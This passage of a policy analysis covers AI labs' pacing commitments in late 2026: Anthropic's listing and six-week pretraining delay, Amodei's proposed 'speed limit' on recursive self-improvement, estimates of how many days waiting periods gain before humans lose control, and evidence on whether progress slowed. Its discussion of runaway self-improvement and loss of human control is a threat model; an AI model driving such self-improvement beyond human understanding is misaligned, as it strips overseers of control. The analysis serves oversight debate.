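The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason for anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly, but a company protecting a commercial lead would say the same. METR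 was at least able to list the important evidence it could not discuss.

### Anthropic's listing and its delayed model

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, at an offer price of $83. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

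On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay. In it he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory. Parekh lists a separate measure, a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improve. Several headlines described the pretraining delay as a delayed release.

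Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to alignment and security, and more than 100 others, including senior leaders, were following. Anthropic had put its most sensitive models on restricted computers. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, many with the help of its own models.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The weekend before, people in the industry had passed around rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would halve its lead.

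The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85, after falling below the offer price the week before. The rise is weak evidence against the argument that the stock market forces a listed lab to race. It reflects only one morning's trading, and delaying a model that nobody could yet buy costs little immediate revenue.

Anthropic also said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but this time it did not wait for them. The delay partly answers Sacks's dare to slow down without a new law, although he might reasonably ask for a delay longer than six weeks.

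### The speed limit in Part 2

Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh, the law would require:

1. A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents.
2. Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block internal training as well as releases.
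3. Embedded evaluators, modelled on bank supervisors.
4. A waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve the next one.
5. Thresholds at which a company must stop training or deploying a model unless its safety and security have kept up.

The first two also cover internal tests, which his September checkpoint might have missed. He also wants states to remain free to pass stronger rules in most areas.

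The fourth principle is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei describes as a spectrum. At one end, AI helps to filter training data, which labs have allowed for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should permit. It is hard to define in law how much help is too much, so he proposes to limit when the help may begin. In a passage that Häggström quotes, he suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

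When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it may use the model for safety and security work.

The effect depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which researchers can go on using. Suppose the new model would let them work k times as fast. In a wait of w days, they complete work that would have taken w / k days with the new model. The wait therefore costs them

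w × (1 − 1/k) days.

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Häggström makes a similar calculation to show how little Anthropic's rule offers. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where people lose control, and that research makes no progress during the waits. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous, and if each model merely doubled the speed of research, the gain would be 42 days. Under the same assumptions, the 90-day rule would gain 540 days, close to the middle of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in September. The longer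 wait could make a real difference, but Amodei wants it to be a law for all frontier labs and has not adopted it at Anthropic.

Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do. He belongs to a camp that wants the labs to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against this in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote replies. If one company stopped alone, that would mostly change which company was in front, as Anthropic had argued in June, unless the stop also persuaded a government to act.

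Anthropic's rule will probably first apply well into 2027, because pretraining of the next model will start in January at the earliest. It could apply sooner if Anthropic gets a major improvement by training an existing model further. The company also decides for itself which models "advance the frontier". Amodei calls these measures experiments, and Anthropic can end them. If it secretly stopped following them, shareholders might sue over false statements, and METR's team might notice.

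Altman and Brockman published their proposal to limit superintelligence the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also asked for shared safety standards and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI's earlier policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, had promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon".

### Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft

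Hassabis and Musk made no promises on behalf of their companies in September. Google and SpaceXAI later signed the Accord, but Microsoft did not.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), an article about that day's two essays, describes training delays at Anthropic and OpenAI but mentions none at the other three companies.

| Company | Promise in September | What it had done by early December |
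|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators with employee-like access | Admitted METR's team, delayed one training run by at least six weeks, paused general releases |
| OpenAI | Evaluators with employee-like access; safeguards that slow progress somewhat | Signed up four groups with narrower access, paused its strongest models for eleven days, added containment rules |
| Google | None of its own | Signed the Accord |
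| SpaceXAI | None of its own | Signed the Accord |
| Microsoft | None on pace | Published draft rules for its models' behaviour |

### Whether progress slowed

The public record shows no slowdown. OpenAI's safety news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, under 5 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the first Astra.

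Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many tests into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. Epoch later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that record.

The two record-setting models came out 67 days apart. At the old rate, the best score would have risen by

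14 × 67 / 365 ≈ 2.6 points

in that time. It rose by 5, almost twice as much. But records come in jumps, and a rate worked out from only two of them could change a lot with the next release. It would be wrong to conclude from this that AI development sped up after the company heads called for a slowdown.

These scores also reflect earlier decisions by the companies. A lab pretrains a model, puts it through reinforcement learning, tests it and often uses it internally before customers see it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. Fable 5.2 came out 58 days after Amodei's first essay, so much of the work on it was probably complete or under way when he wrote the essay. Anthropic had not yet begun pretraining the model it delayed.

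Even when that model arrives, the delay may be hard to see. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points, and OpenAI's eleven-day pause to about 0.4. If the pace fell by half, the best score would still take more than eight months to fall five points behind the old trend.

The index could also show a slowdown that isn't happening. If Anthropic doesn't release its next models to the public but continues to train them and use them for research, its public scores will stay the same while its real capabilities grow. People outside the company would then have more reason to worry, because they would know less about its models.

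To tell whether development has slowed, researchers would need information from inside the labs: the planned and actual start dates of each large training run, how much computing power went into making models more capable, and how the best internal model scored on the same tests each month. They would also need to know how much those models speed up research, because a lab could run fewer experiments and still advance faster if AI helped it choose better ones.

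In November OpenAI released figures on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign and Amodei also praised. The figures would be most useful if OpenAI kept publishing them for unreleased models on fixed dates. Anthropic has shown METR evidence of how fast its research is accelerating, but most of that evidence isn't public. METR could still publish how many weeks later each large run began than Anthropic had planned before September. Rivals would learn almost nothing from that figure about how to build a better model.
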